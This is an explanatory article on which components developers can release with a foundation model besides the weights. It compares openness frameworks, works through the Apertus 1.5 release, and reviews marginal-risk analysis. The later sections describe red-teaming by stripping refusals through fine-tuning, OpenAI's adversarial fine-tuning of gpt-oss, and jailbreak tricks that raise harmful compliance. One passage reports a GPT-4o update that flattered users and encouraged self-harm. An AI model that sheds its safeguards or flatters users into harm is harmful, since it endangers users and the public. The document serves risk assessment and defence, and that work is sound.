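# What to release with a foundation model besides its weights: components for risk analysis and for replication

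## What a model release consists of

A foundation model is a machine-learning model with general abilities that people can adapt to many tasks, such as conversation, translation, programming or image analysis. The best known are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. After training a model, the developer has to decide how much of it to release. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and sell access to it, or publish the weights, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. The developer can also publish or withhold the training data, the code, the settings, the records of the training run, the test results, and copies of the model saved during training.

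The usual terms don't help much in choosing what to release. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) complain in *The Model Openness Framework* that developers advertise models as "open source" when they have published the weights and little else. "Open" can refer to the licence, the number of parts released or how thorough those parts are, and a reader cannot tell which is meant. A list of the parts is more useful than the label, and the parts follow from how developers build a model.

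### How developers make a model, and what each stage leaves behind

The developer starts by gathering text, and often images and audio, then runs programs that filter out unwanted material, remove duplicates and take out questions that will later be used to test the model. This stage produces the datasets, the processing code and, if the developer kept good records, an account of where the data came from.

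Pretraining is the next and largest stage. A training program feeds the data to the model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The program measures the error (the loss), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Pretraining produces the base weights. It also leaves the training code, configuration settings such as the batch size (how many examples go into each adjustment), and telemetry such as the curve of the loss over time. It may also leave intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

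A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so the developer post-trains it to shape how it answers. The developer first fine-tunes the model on example answers, then trains it further on preferences (pairs of answers with the better one marked) or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program or a second model scores the attempts. Post-training can produce instruction datasets, preference pairs, guidelines for the people who rated answers, a reward model that does the scoring, and the post-trained weights. Other language models now write much of this material. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, give the example of NVIDIA's Nemotron, whose post-training data for mathematics and coding consist largely of model-generated responses. They hold that a full release includes an account of how the developer generated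 such data.

The evaluation materials are the test questions, the code that runs them, and the results. Finally, the developer writes inference code, which runs the trained model, and may add filters that block harmful requests.

In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) sort the components of a release by type. Their scheme, which came out of a workshop held by Mozilla and Columbia University, has four kinds of dataset, seven kinds of code and four kinds of weights. They add that a model need not have every component. Some models have no preference data or reward model, so a component missing from a release has not necessarily been withheld.

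### Solaiman's three categories

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) puts each component of a release in one of three categories according to its most straightforward use. Someone deciding what to publish usually cares more about what others can do with a component than about whether it is code or data.

Access to the model itself covers the weights and the ability to query, adapt or otherwise examine the model. Most of her paper is about degrees of access, which range from a system that nobody outside the developer can use, through a hosted chat page or a programming interface (API), to weights that anyone can download. Her account of these degrees also gives reasons for withholding the model, though she doesn't list them separately. A developer can monitor API users and cut them off, but it can hardly track what people do with a downloaded copy, and they can disable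 the safety filters.

Components for risk analysis give further insight into the model, its capabilities and the decisions behind it. Solaiman lists here:

- documentation of the development process and of the system's risks
- the training data and the fine-tuning data, with an account of how the developer chose and collected them
- information on the crowdworkers and others who helped adapt the model
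- results of any evaluations that researchers and the developer ran on the base model

She writes that developers may withhold these because of intellectual property rights, consent or privacy. Much of this material belongs to other people or describes them.

The components for replication are the training code, configuration settings, training telemetry and a technical paper detailing the training process. Developers withhold these components because of concerns about competition, intellectual property and misuse. Solaiman calls them high-risk for misuse because people can repurpose them for harmful ends. She supports this claim with one citation and no measurement, so it is better read as a reason developers give than as an established finding.

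She also warns that the categories overlap. Replicating a model requires all of its original training data, which she classes under risk analysis, and auditors can study replication components for social effects such as bias. The overlap matters more than the two sentences she gives it suggest, because the reasons for withholding components overlap too. If a developer withholds training code for fear that someone will build a harmful copy, the same fear applies to the training data, which any exact copy needs. A developer that publishes its data only so that outsiders can look for bias also supplies a necessary input for retraining. A developer that wants to allow scrutiny but prevent replication therefore cannot decide what to release by category and has to consider each component separately.

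The table below lists the main components and how each is used in risk analysis and in replication. Many of the uses come from a component guide in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). An asterisk marks a component that Solaiman's passage does not name; its category is inferred from its most direct use.

| Component | Category | Direct use | Second use |
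|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Model access | Run and fine-tune the model | Study its internal workings |
| Hosted or API access | Model access | Query the model | Test its behaviour from outside |
| Pretraining data | Risk analysis | Search for bias, private text or leaked test questions | Retrain the model |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | Risk analysis | See which answers the developer rewarded | Repeat the post-training |
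| Information on human raters | Risk analysis | Learn whose judgments shaped the answers | Collect similar ratings |
| Evaluation results | Risk analysis | Learn the measured abilities and hazards | Check whether a replica performs as well |
| Evaluation code and questions* | Risk analysis | Repeat the tests | Score a replica during training |
| Interpretability tools* | Risk analysis | Relate behaviour to internal computations | Alter the behaviour |
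| Reasoning traces* | Risk analysis | Inspect the steps before an answer | Train another model on them |
| Safety classifiers* | None fits; risk analysis is nearest | Block harmful requests and answers | Study the safeguard, or learn to evade it |
| Technical paper | Replication | Follow the training process | Find decisions that bear on risk |
| Training code | Replication | Run training from start to finish | Look for manipulation of the data's order |
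| Data-processing code* | Replication | Rebuild the dataset from raw sources | See what the developer filtered out |
| Configuration settings | Replication | Skip a costly search for good values | Fine-tune released weights more effectively |
| Training telemetry | Replication | Compare a new run with the original | Check the developer's account of the run |
| Intermediate checkpoints* | Replication | Continue training from an earlier point | Study when a behaviour appears |

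Four of the starred items need a word of explanation, because they have grown in importance since Solaiman wrote.

Intermediate checkpoints fit Solaiman's scheme well enough as replication components, though much of their value to researchers is in showing how a model changes during training. Interpretability tools are programs that relate a model's internal computations to its behavior. Solaiman counts the ability to examine a model as part of access but doesn't mention tools for doing so, even though weights are nearly impossible to interpret without them.

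Reasoning traces are the intermediate steps that many recent models write before a final answer. In a release, they appear both as training examples and as output from the finished model. The training examples belong with the fine-tuning data, where Zingg and colleagues put them. The developer can show the output traces to each user or hide them. Both kinds can be used for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

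Safety classifiers are separate models or filters that label requests and answers as harmful. Their direct use is to protect a running product, so they fit poorly among components for risk analysis or for replication. Basdevant and colleagues classify them better by treating safeguards, along with documentation and licensing, as attributes that can attach to any part of a system. They also note that safety measures belong to the system more than to the model. A developer can publish weights with or without a classifier, or publish the classifier alone.

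### Why the combination matters more than the count

Seger and colleagues, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, write that the more of these parts a developer releases, the easier it becomes for others to reproduce, modify and use the model. Their component guide shows that some parts make more difference than others.

According to the guide, trained weights are of no use on their own. With the model's architecture (the code that specifies its layers and how they connect), anyone can run or fine-tune the model using very little compute. Inference code adds little, since a competent programmer can write it or have a chatbot do so. Good configuration settings spare other developers an expensive search. The code that cleaned, labelled and loaded the data saves work for anyone trying to produce comparable weights.

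Releasing training code without weights helps only those who already have data and computing power. Seger and colleagues give the example of Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta published the code but gave the weights only to researchers whom it approved case by case. A week later someone leaked the weights, so outsiders had both. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that the computing for a frontier model cost 10 to 100 million dollars at the time, so the code alone would have let very few outsiders produce a comparable model.

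Their guide also lists tacit knowledge, the know-how of the engineers who developed the model. They describe it as often very helpful and sometimes necessary for training advanced models. Developers can't upload this knowledge, so a release can include every file and still lack it.

All of this is inferred from how training works. Seger and colleagues did not test whether teams could rebuild a model from different sets of components, and they call for research into what each combination makes possible. A year later, Basdevant and colleagues still listed the minimum set of components for reproducing a model as an open question.

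### Three other ways to divide a release

Solaiman's categories describe uses, but they give developers no way to determine when a release is complete and users no way to compare two releases. Several groups have built schemes for these purposes.

White and colleagues define 17 components and group them into three classes, each including everything in the class below it. Their framework comes from the community around the Linux Foundation and keeps that community's insistence on standard open licences.

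- **Class III, Open Model**, is the entry level: the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card (a short document on what the model is for and how it performs), a data card (the same for a dataset) and, optionally, sample outputs.
- **Class II, Open Tooling**, adds the code for training and testing, inference code, evaluation code, evaluation data, and supporting libraries and tools.
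- **Class I, Open Science**, adds a research paper, the datasets, the data-processing code, intermediate checkpoints with their log files and, optionally, metadata.

White and colleagues' classes group components differently from Solaiman's categories. The lowest, Class III, already mixes model access with risk analysis, while the training data, her chief risk-analysis component, are required only in the highest class. A Class III release therefore includes test scores but not the code to check them, and White and colleagues acknowledge that this class lacks the transparency needed to confirm all of a developer's claims. The order of the classes is also fixed. A developer that publishes its weights and all its training data, but not its training code, gets no further than Class III, although an auditor looking for private or biased text might well prefer that release to a Class II one. White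 and colleagues argue that classes guide developers better than a calculated score would, which is fair, but the guidance assumes that everyone wants the components in the same order. The scheme also relies on developers to classify their own models and on the community to dispute false claims.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, takes a yes-or-no approach in its Open Source AI Definition 1.0. A system qualifies if people are free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, which requires access to what the definition calls the preferred form for making modifications. InfoQ (2024), a trade publication, summarises the three elements of that form for a machine-learning system as data information, code and parameters. The code must be the complete source for processing the data and for training. The parameters are the weights,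 with which InfoQ groups intermediate training states. Data information, the contested element, is a description of the data's sources, selection, labelling and processing that is detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, not the data itself.

In its published answers to questions, the Open Source Initiative defends this by denying that training data are to a model what source code is to a program. A programmer who wants to change a program edits the source, but people who want to change a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data. This describes everyday fine-tuning well but leaves out one kind of modification. Basdevant and colleagues point out that if some of the training data turn out to be fraudulent, or someone withdraws consent to their use, there seems to be no simple way to remove that information from the model without retraining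 the whole system, which requires the data. The Initiative also grants that the data are important for studying a system, and the freedom to study is one of its four freedoms. Zingg and colleagues side with the critics and consider data information insufficient for calling a model's data open.

Their own division has only three parts: weights, data and pipeline. Data count as open if the developer publishes all or a large portion of what it used at every training stage. A list of web addresses can suffice, as long as others can largely reconstruct the pool from it, but they rate this as weaker, since pages change and disappear. The pipeline is everything else needed to understand how the developer built the model. At a minimum it means documentation and the code for data processing, training, post-training, evaluation, loading and serving; settings, checkpoints, logs and evaluation results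 are extras on which they find no consensus. They then classify current models, as of October 2026:

| What the developer publishes | Examples from Zingg and colleagues |
|---|---|
| None of the three | OpenAI GPT-5 family, Anthropic Claude, Google Gemini 3, xAI Grok 4 |
| Data, pipeline or both, but not weights | No notable examples |
| Weights only | Meta Llama 4, Alibaba Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Google Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3, Moonshot Kimi K2 |
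| Weights and data | Zyphra Zamba2, SEA-LION v1 (Singapore), Locai Labs Jupiter-N-120B (UK) |
| Weights and pipeline | ALIA (Spain) |
| All three | Ai2 OLMo, EleutherAI Pythia, Hugging Face SmolLM3, Marin, NVIDIA Nemotron 3, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) |

For most of the models, developers released nothing, only the weights, or all three components. Few models have any other combination. ALIA is the only model with its combination, which could satisfy the Open Source AI Definition if its data were described in enough detail.

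The empty row is for developers that publish their data or training code but not their weights. This is technically possible, and it might appeal to someone worried mainly about misuse of the finished model. Zingg and colleagues do not say why no notable developer does it. A likely reason is that published data expose a developer to copyright claims and published code helps its rivals, while users have no model to run and so cannot adopt it in return. The table tracks data and whole pipelines. If it also counted model cards and test results, the row would have entries, because developers of closed models do publish those. Anthropic, for example, published a model card with evaluations for Claude 2 but did not publish the weights. In Solaiman's terms, such a model card is a risk-analysis component, and developers commonly release these without the weights.

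Nemotron 3 and SmolLM3, in the last row, count as fully transparent under the "large portion" rule, although some of their training data is not public. According to the table's footnotes, NVIDIA lacked the right to redistribute some of Nemotron 3's data, and a small fraction of SmolLM3's is unreleased. Solaiman's stricter remark about the entire original training data implies that outsiders could not replicate either model exactly. Zingg and colleagues argue that even if nothing were missing, outsiders would have no practical way to confirm that the published data and pipeline produced the published weights.

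### A worked example: Apertus 1.5

Apertus is a family of language models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS. Version 1.5 comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The release is about as complete as any current one, so it is a good test of whether the three categories cover everything. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) groups the published items into models, code and datasets, but sorting them by use gives a rather different grouping.

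**Model access.** Users can download the two finished models after accepting an acceptable-use policy. The developers also published the base models and a version from after each stage of post-training. The smaller model has five versions: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, one after reinforcement learning, one after preference training, and the final model, which went through a last stage of alignment to the project's charter. The larger model has four because it did not go through that last stage. Further checkpoints from within the stages are available alongside the finished models.

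These stage versions belong in at least two categories: model access, because anyone can run them, and replication components, because a team repeating the post-training can compare its own model with the original after each step. They also help with risk analysis. If the final model refuses harmless requests, a tester can check the earlier versions to find the stage at which the refusals began.

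**Risk analysis.** The report gives results on safety benchmarks, over-refusal and hallucination, and an appendix covers manual tests before release in areas such as weapons, offensive cybersecurity and health advice. These results have little use beyond analysis. The developers also published data that auditors can search and other developers can train on. It consists of a list of all training datasets with versions and licences, the mixture for supervised fine-tuning, a pool of annotated answers, the preference pairs built from that pool, and four datasets that the developers curated themselves.

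The charter is a public statement of the principles that should guide the models' behaviour. It documents what the developers intended, so testers can check the models against it. Zingg and colleagues report that in Apertus's alignment stage, a language model scored candidate answers partly against the charter. Anyone repeating that stage would need the text, so the charter also belongs under replication. None of the schemes above has a category for such a document. Xu and colleagues add one, naming "open values" as a fifth kind of openness beside weights, data, code and recipes.

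The report mentions transparency documentation, based on the EU AI Act's template, as part of the Apertus 1.0 release of September 2025. These documents remain relevant to version 1.5, which continues the training of the 1.0 models, because 15 trillion of the smaller model's roughly 19 trillion pretraining tokens date from version 1.0. They belong only under risk analysis, since a disclosure form is not a basis for retraining a model. The newer dataset list covers the tokens added since version 1.0.

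**Replication.** The main inventory lists 14 code repositories, including the training framework, the tokenizer that turns images and audio into tokens, the data-processing and post-training code, and several evaluation suites. The report also has an appendix of training configurations. The tokenizer also belongs under model access, because the model cannot process images without it, and the evaluation suites also belong under risk analysis. Anyone repeating the whole process would also need the data and code released with version 1.0.

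Most of what the Apertus developers published thus belongs to more than one category, and the items in only one are mainly reports of results. Zingg and colleagues count the release as fully transparent, but its standing under the Model Openness Framework is less certain. Class I requires training log files, and the main inventory lists none. The framework also excludes releases that attach acceptable-use restrictions to an open licence, and every user of Apertus 1.5 must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the finished models.

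## Work out what the weights alone allow

The first decision is whether to publish the weights, because it changes what every other component does. Good configuration settings make fine-tuning easier only for people who have a model to fine-tune. Interpretability tools work only with access to the weights. A safety classifier protects a hosted model as long as the developer keeps the classifier running, but users who run their own copy of the model can leave the classifier out. Publishing any file is hard to undo, but the weights are the component people can use as soon as they download it.

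### What the weights make possible, and what they leave out

Anyone with the weights can run the model offline, on their own computer or a rented server, without an account and without the developer seeing their requests. The main limit is hardware, and how much is needed depends on the model's size. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, are about 400 times larger than others. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that running and fine-tuning models at the top of that range takes serious computing power and expertise. Their framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its GLM models.

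Holders of the weights can also fine-tune the model for a new purpose, shrink it to fit cheaper hardware, or merge it with another. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes those services as more restrictive and more expensive. Researchers can read the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes an input, which most hosted services don't expose. Anyone with the weights can also distil the model by training another on its answers. A closed provider can limit how many answers a customer collects or close the account, but someone with downloaded weights is limited only by computing power and a licence that the developer will struggle to enforce.

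The weights don't reveal what the developer trained the model on. This weakens even simple checks, because a high test score means little if the model saw the questions in training. The weights also don't let anyone trace a behaviour to its cause. A tester can show that a model is biased, and perhaps find where in the network the bias is, but Kapoor and colleagues note that working out how bias passes from data to model requires comparing the two. With only the weights, nobody can retrain the model with one change, such as leaving out a single data source, to see what difference it makes.

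Weights alone provide the working model that someone needs for misuse, but only part of what an auditor needs. A developer that publishes nothing else therefore takes on most of the misuse risk and gives up much of the scrutiny that a fuller release could have brought.

### Weights cannot be recalled, and safeguards do not last

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year and which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. A hosting site can stop further downloads, but existing copies keep working and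 their owners can pass them on.

The developer can publish a corrected version, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that nobody can make sure every existing copy receives a safety update. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open weights as a problem that countries share.

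A developer that delays releasing a model's weights loses time and goodwill but can still release them later, whereas it can't undo a release. That's a reason to do the analysis before publication, though not by itself a reason to withhold the weights.

Safeguards do little to change this. Anyone who runs a private copy can leave out external filters. Refusals are trained into the weights, but further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues write that people can remove any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so tamper-resistant training can at best make removal onerous. They count thousands of publicly shared text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

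Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result, which ordinary users can then use without any special skill. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident, so a company that adapts an open model shouldn't assume that the original safety results still hold for its version.

Trained refusals are still worth having because they protect ordinary users and deter people who won't go to any trouble. But anyone deciding what to release should assume that refusals give no protection against a determined user. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data looks more durable, because it leaves less hazardous knowledge in the model for anyone to recover.

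### Marginal risk in six steps

The usual test for whether to release a model is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model's ability to help with something harmful doesn't settle the question, because a search engine can help too. By January 2025, Bengio's panel reported broad agreement that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness.

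Kapoor and colleagues, 25 researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, broke the analysis into six steps. They worked through an example on sexual images of real people, altered or generated without consent, where the relevant models are open image generators:

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people who would commit it and their resources. Here they are individuals and online groups who target people they know or public figures.
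2. **Establish the existing risk without open models.** Photo-editing software has served this purpose for years. Before the current image generators, users of a single Telegram bot had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removal across platforms. Attempts to restrict the software have done little, because it is widespread and runs on ordinary devices.
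4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person, and once someone shares that version, non-experts can use it far more easily than photo-editing software. Closed developers can enforce restrictions that users of open models easily get around. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents.
5. **Ask how easily society can defend against the new risk.** Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread isn't feasible. Acting against versions tailored to this use, and against distribution of the images, is feasible.
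6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Better safeguards in future models would do nothing about the models already in circulation, and moderation on large platforms leaves small or encrypted ones untouched.

They conclude that open models add considerable risk here. The same steps led to the opposite conclusion for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for these searches, defenders could use the new models too, and in February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. One strength of the method is that it doesn't always favour release.

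Such an analysis can also go out of date quickly. The low rating for vulnerability searches, given in 2024, was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Casper and colleagues wrote that developers of closed models were reporting models close to critical risk thresholds, and cited estimates that open models trailed the frontier by only 6 to 12 months. The 2024 rating is therefore not a reliable basis for a release decision today.

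Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete. They noted that the gaps don't make these studies wrong, but the studies did not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk. A lack of evidence at step four is therefore a weak basis for confidence that open models do or don't increase the risk.

### The objection that small risks add up

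Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that scores three points higher on some dangerous task than the best open model before it. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Together, they have raised the score by 30 points without anyone deciding that this was acceptable. As Bengio and colleagues write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), small increases in marginal risk can accumulate into a substantial increase overall.

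Two points partly answer this objection. A developer controls only its own release, and if a nearly equal model is already out, withholding its own changes little. Kapoor and colleagues also allow baselines other than the newest rival, including hypothetical ones such as a restricted release of the same model. A developer could, for example, compare its model with the open models available on a fixed date, which would make the accumulation visible.

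The objection still holds if marginal risk is the only test. OpenAI's researchers accept this in their study of gpt-oss and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because releases that each add a little risk could together make open models dangerous. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release. Neither measure helps much once a competitor has passed the threshold. That is a coordination problem between developers, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework can identify such problems but not solve them.

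### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

For open weights, marginal-risk analysis needs to measure what the model can do in the hands of a malicious user. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe taking a near-final copy of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and trying to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

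The researchers assumed a strong adversary with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could not train a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one. Acting as this adversary, they first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with mild tuning the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and on 264 hacking exercises from security competitions.

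For comparison, they used OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could, for instance, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A result below o3 was therefore reassuring by OpenAI's own standard.

The extra training made a large difference in biology. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the model as released scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. In tests run with SecureBio,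 a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

The extra training had very little effect on cybersecurity performance. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model must chain many steps, every model scored zero without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy tool use.

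Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. They say the results were one factor in OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with open models probably overstates the gap between OpenAI's model and its three rivals. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the rivals, so their worst case is higher than their scores. The estimate of absolute risk, however, may be too low. The researchers list small training sets and simple tools among their limitations, and a real adversary might do better with more data and better tools. An adversary also has years to try, since OpenAI can't withdraw the weights, and can use tools that didn't exist in August 2025. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio's involvement makes this less of a concern.

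### Apertus 1.5 with its refusals removed

Xu and colleagues, the Swiss developers of Apertus 1.5, reasoned that refusals would not last once the weights were released, so they made a version of every release candidate with the refusals removed and tested it alongside the normal one. A single harm that the manual tests showed to be both likely and severe was enough to block the release. The team tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, which they included as a language with less training data.

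They also gave outside evaluators early access to the candidates, including the versions without refusals. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland examined hacking, the Spiez Laboratory of the Swiss civil protection office examined weapons of mass destruction, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus looked at overall risk.

The versions without refusals produced realistic-looking weapons instructions, but these lacked the information needed to carry them out at home and offered nothing beyond what is on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found the models to be of limited use for hacking, and significantly less useful than other common open-weight models. The versions without refusals complied with requests connected with sexual abuse no better than similar models without refusals that anyone could already download. This last result directly measures marginal risk, because it compares the models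 with what an abuser already has.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is that the models aren't capable enough. In one benchmark, the normal 8-billion-parameter model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% when testers used known tricks for getting round refusals. Limited capability is a reasonable defence for a medium-sized model, but it weakens as the models improve. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge rose by about two points between versions 1.0 and 1.5, along with general ability.

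The Swiss team's tests were narrower than OpenAI's because they looked for what the model already knew, while OpenAI also trained its model to become more dangerous. The weapons scenario assumed a moderately skilled person working at home, so it left out biological and nuclear weapons, which need specialised equipment or components that are hard to obtain. The team keeps its test criteria private because they could help malicious users, so most readers cannot check the verdict themselves, although the team provides the full review on request.

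### From test results to a decision

Neither study says what result should stop a release. Tse and colleagues try to fill this gap by sorting models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk after release | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have stripped of safeguards or fine-tuned for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
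| Yellow | Tolerable only with measures by the developer and by hosting platforms | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users or researchers, or offers an API while it evaluates a release of the weights |
| Red | Past a red line in a field such as biological threats or hacking | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates again |

The condition for green covers modified versions, so a developer can't claim it by testing only the model as shipped. Yellow is the hardest case because the developer of a closed model would manage the risk by checking who its users are and filtering what they ask, and neither is possible once the weights are public. The options in the table all keep the weights under some control, at least for a time. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 by letting vetted security partners test the model before it published the weights. If a model turns out to be red after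 release, the developer can only help others cope with the risk.

Tse and colleagues place a model by weighing its capabilities, where people will use it and who might misuse it against society's capacity to absorb the harm. They argue that danger thresholds should be set at a lower level of capability for open models than for closed ones. They also call for outside audits and the most intensive testing when a model is more capable than the best closed models, and for much less when it is far behind them.

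Apertus 1.5 appears to belong in the green zone, based on its developers' evidence. gpt-oss is harder to place because it stayed below OpenAI's own threshold but was generally the strongest open model in biology, and the framework recommends lower thresholds for open models. The framework relies on holistic judgment rather than a score to assign zones, so reviewers could reasonably disagree. One of its two sponsors also has its own models to release. The framework is useful because it requires developers to say in advance which findings would stop them from releasing a model.

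### What downstream users gain

A risk analysis is only part of a release decision. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their six steps include no way to weigh the benefits of a release or the downsides of not releasing, both of which are considerable.

Local deployment matters most to organisations that can't send their data to someone else, such as hospitals and banks. It also works without an internet connection, and it doesn't require unusual hardware. OnPrem.ai, one of the outside organisations that tried Apertus 1.5 before release, compressed the 70-billion-parameter model to run on a single 96-gigabyte graphics processor, with room for more than 200,000 tokens of text.

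With the weights, users can customise a model for a language or profession that its developer neglected. They can also change what the model counts as acceptable, which developers of closed models decide for all users. Starting from the weights also avoids the cost of training the model. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about 6 million dollars at early 2024 rental prices.

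People who have a model's weights don't depend on a vendor, so nobody can withdraw the model from them or change it overnight. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, which prevents researchers from repeating earlier work, and a public authority may need a system whose behaviour stays fixed. But once the weights are released, the developer also can't recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

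These gains have limits. Developers of open models rarely see how people use their models, so they lack the feedback that closed developers learn from. Users also have to run the model and keep it safe, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that nobody has settled how developers and users should divide that responsibility.

### How this step goes wrong

The most common mistake is to test only the model as released. Wallace and colleagues criticise developers of earlier open-weight models for estimating harm by how often the released model refused unsafe requests. An attacker will remove that refusal behaviour first. gpt-oss scored zero on the biological threat questions because it refused them, so this test alone would have made it look harmless.

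In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) reviewed what leading developers had disclosed by July 2025. Meta said it had evaluated its Llama models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks but published neither methods nor results, and they knew of no attempt by Meta to remove the safeguards before testing. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1. They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. Tse and colleagues cite the paper's evidence that this gap widens as models grow, which makes testing models with their safeguards intact most misleading for the largest ones.

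A subtler error is to only remove the refusals, when a capable adversary would also add training and tools. Both mattered for biology in gpt-oss. A good result can also become outdated, so Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change to the training data, the post-training, the tools the model can use or the form of release.

The track record of open-weight models is a poor substitute for this analysis. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of these models, but warns against taking that as evidence of safety. Past models were weaker, so their record is weak evidence of how safe the next one will be.

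## Document the model and publish its evaluation results

A developer can publish documentation and test results without releasing the weights, as happened with Claude 2. These components carry much less risk than the weights do. A description of a test rarely helps anyone misuse a model, and a developer can correct a document after publishing it.

### What the documents contain, and who needs them

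A model card is the shortest of the usual documents. The cards for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss models from the earlier sections, include instructions for use and a list of software that can run the models. A system card is longer and covers both the model and the safeguards around it in the finished product. An evaluation report, written by the developer or an outside group, describes one set of tests in detail. Developers use these names loosely, so a document's contents are a more reliable sign of its type than its title.

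A downstream deployer, such as a hospital or a software company building on the model, needs to know whether the model will work for its purpose and what it has to guard against. The list of limitations is usually the most useful part of the documentation, because it can describe problems that an average over many benchmarks would hide. For example, Xu and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Apertus answered 71.5% of the short factual questions in one test incorrectly, answered 15.2% correctly, and declined the rest. This matters to anyone planning to use it as a reference work. They also warn that the models cannot combine step-by-step reasoning with calls to outside tools, and that the models sometimes name another company as their developer, particularly in less common languages.

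An outside auditor needs to know how the developers got their results and what they omitted. To judge this, the auditor needs details of the exact version tested, the active safeguards, the prompts and the scoring method, along with examples of failures. Solaiman adds that audits are needed both before and after release, because some effects appear only once people use a system. Documentation published at launch can't cover those effects.

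### A score, its method, and the means to rerun it

Developers disclose test results at three levels of detail. At the lowest level, they publish only a score. At the next, they also report which version of the test they used, how many worked examples the model saw, what settings it ran with, and who or what judged the answers. At the highest, they also publish the prompts, the code and the model's raw outputs, so others can rerun the test or rescore the same answers.

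Raw outputs can reveal large errors in how a model was scored. In the Apertus team's comparison of models that read images, EuroVLM-9B scored 15.8% on AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams. The scoring code accepted only the letter of an answer, but EuroVLM wrote its answer in prose 74.6% of the time. When Xu and colleagues scored the same outputs with a program that could read prose, the model got 64.3%. A reader with only the first score would conclude that the model can barely read a diagram. A careful description of the scoring method might have made that reader suspicious, but finding the right score required the raw outputs.

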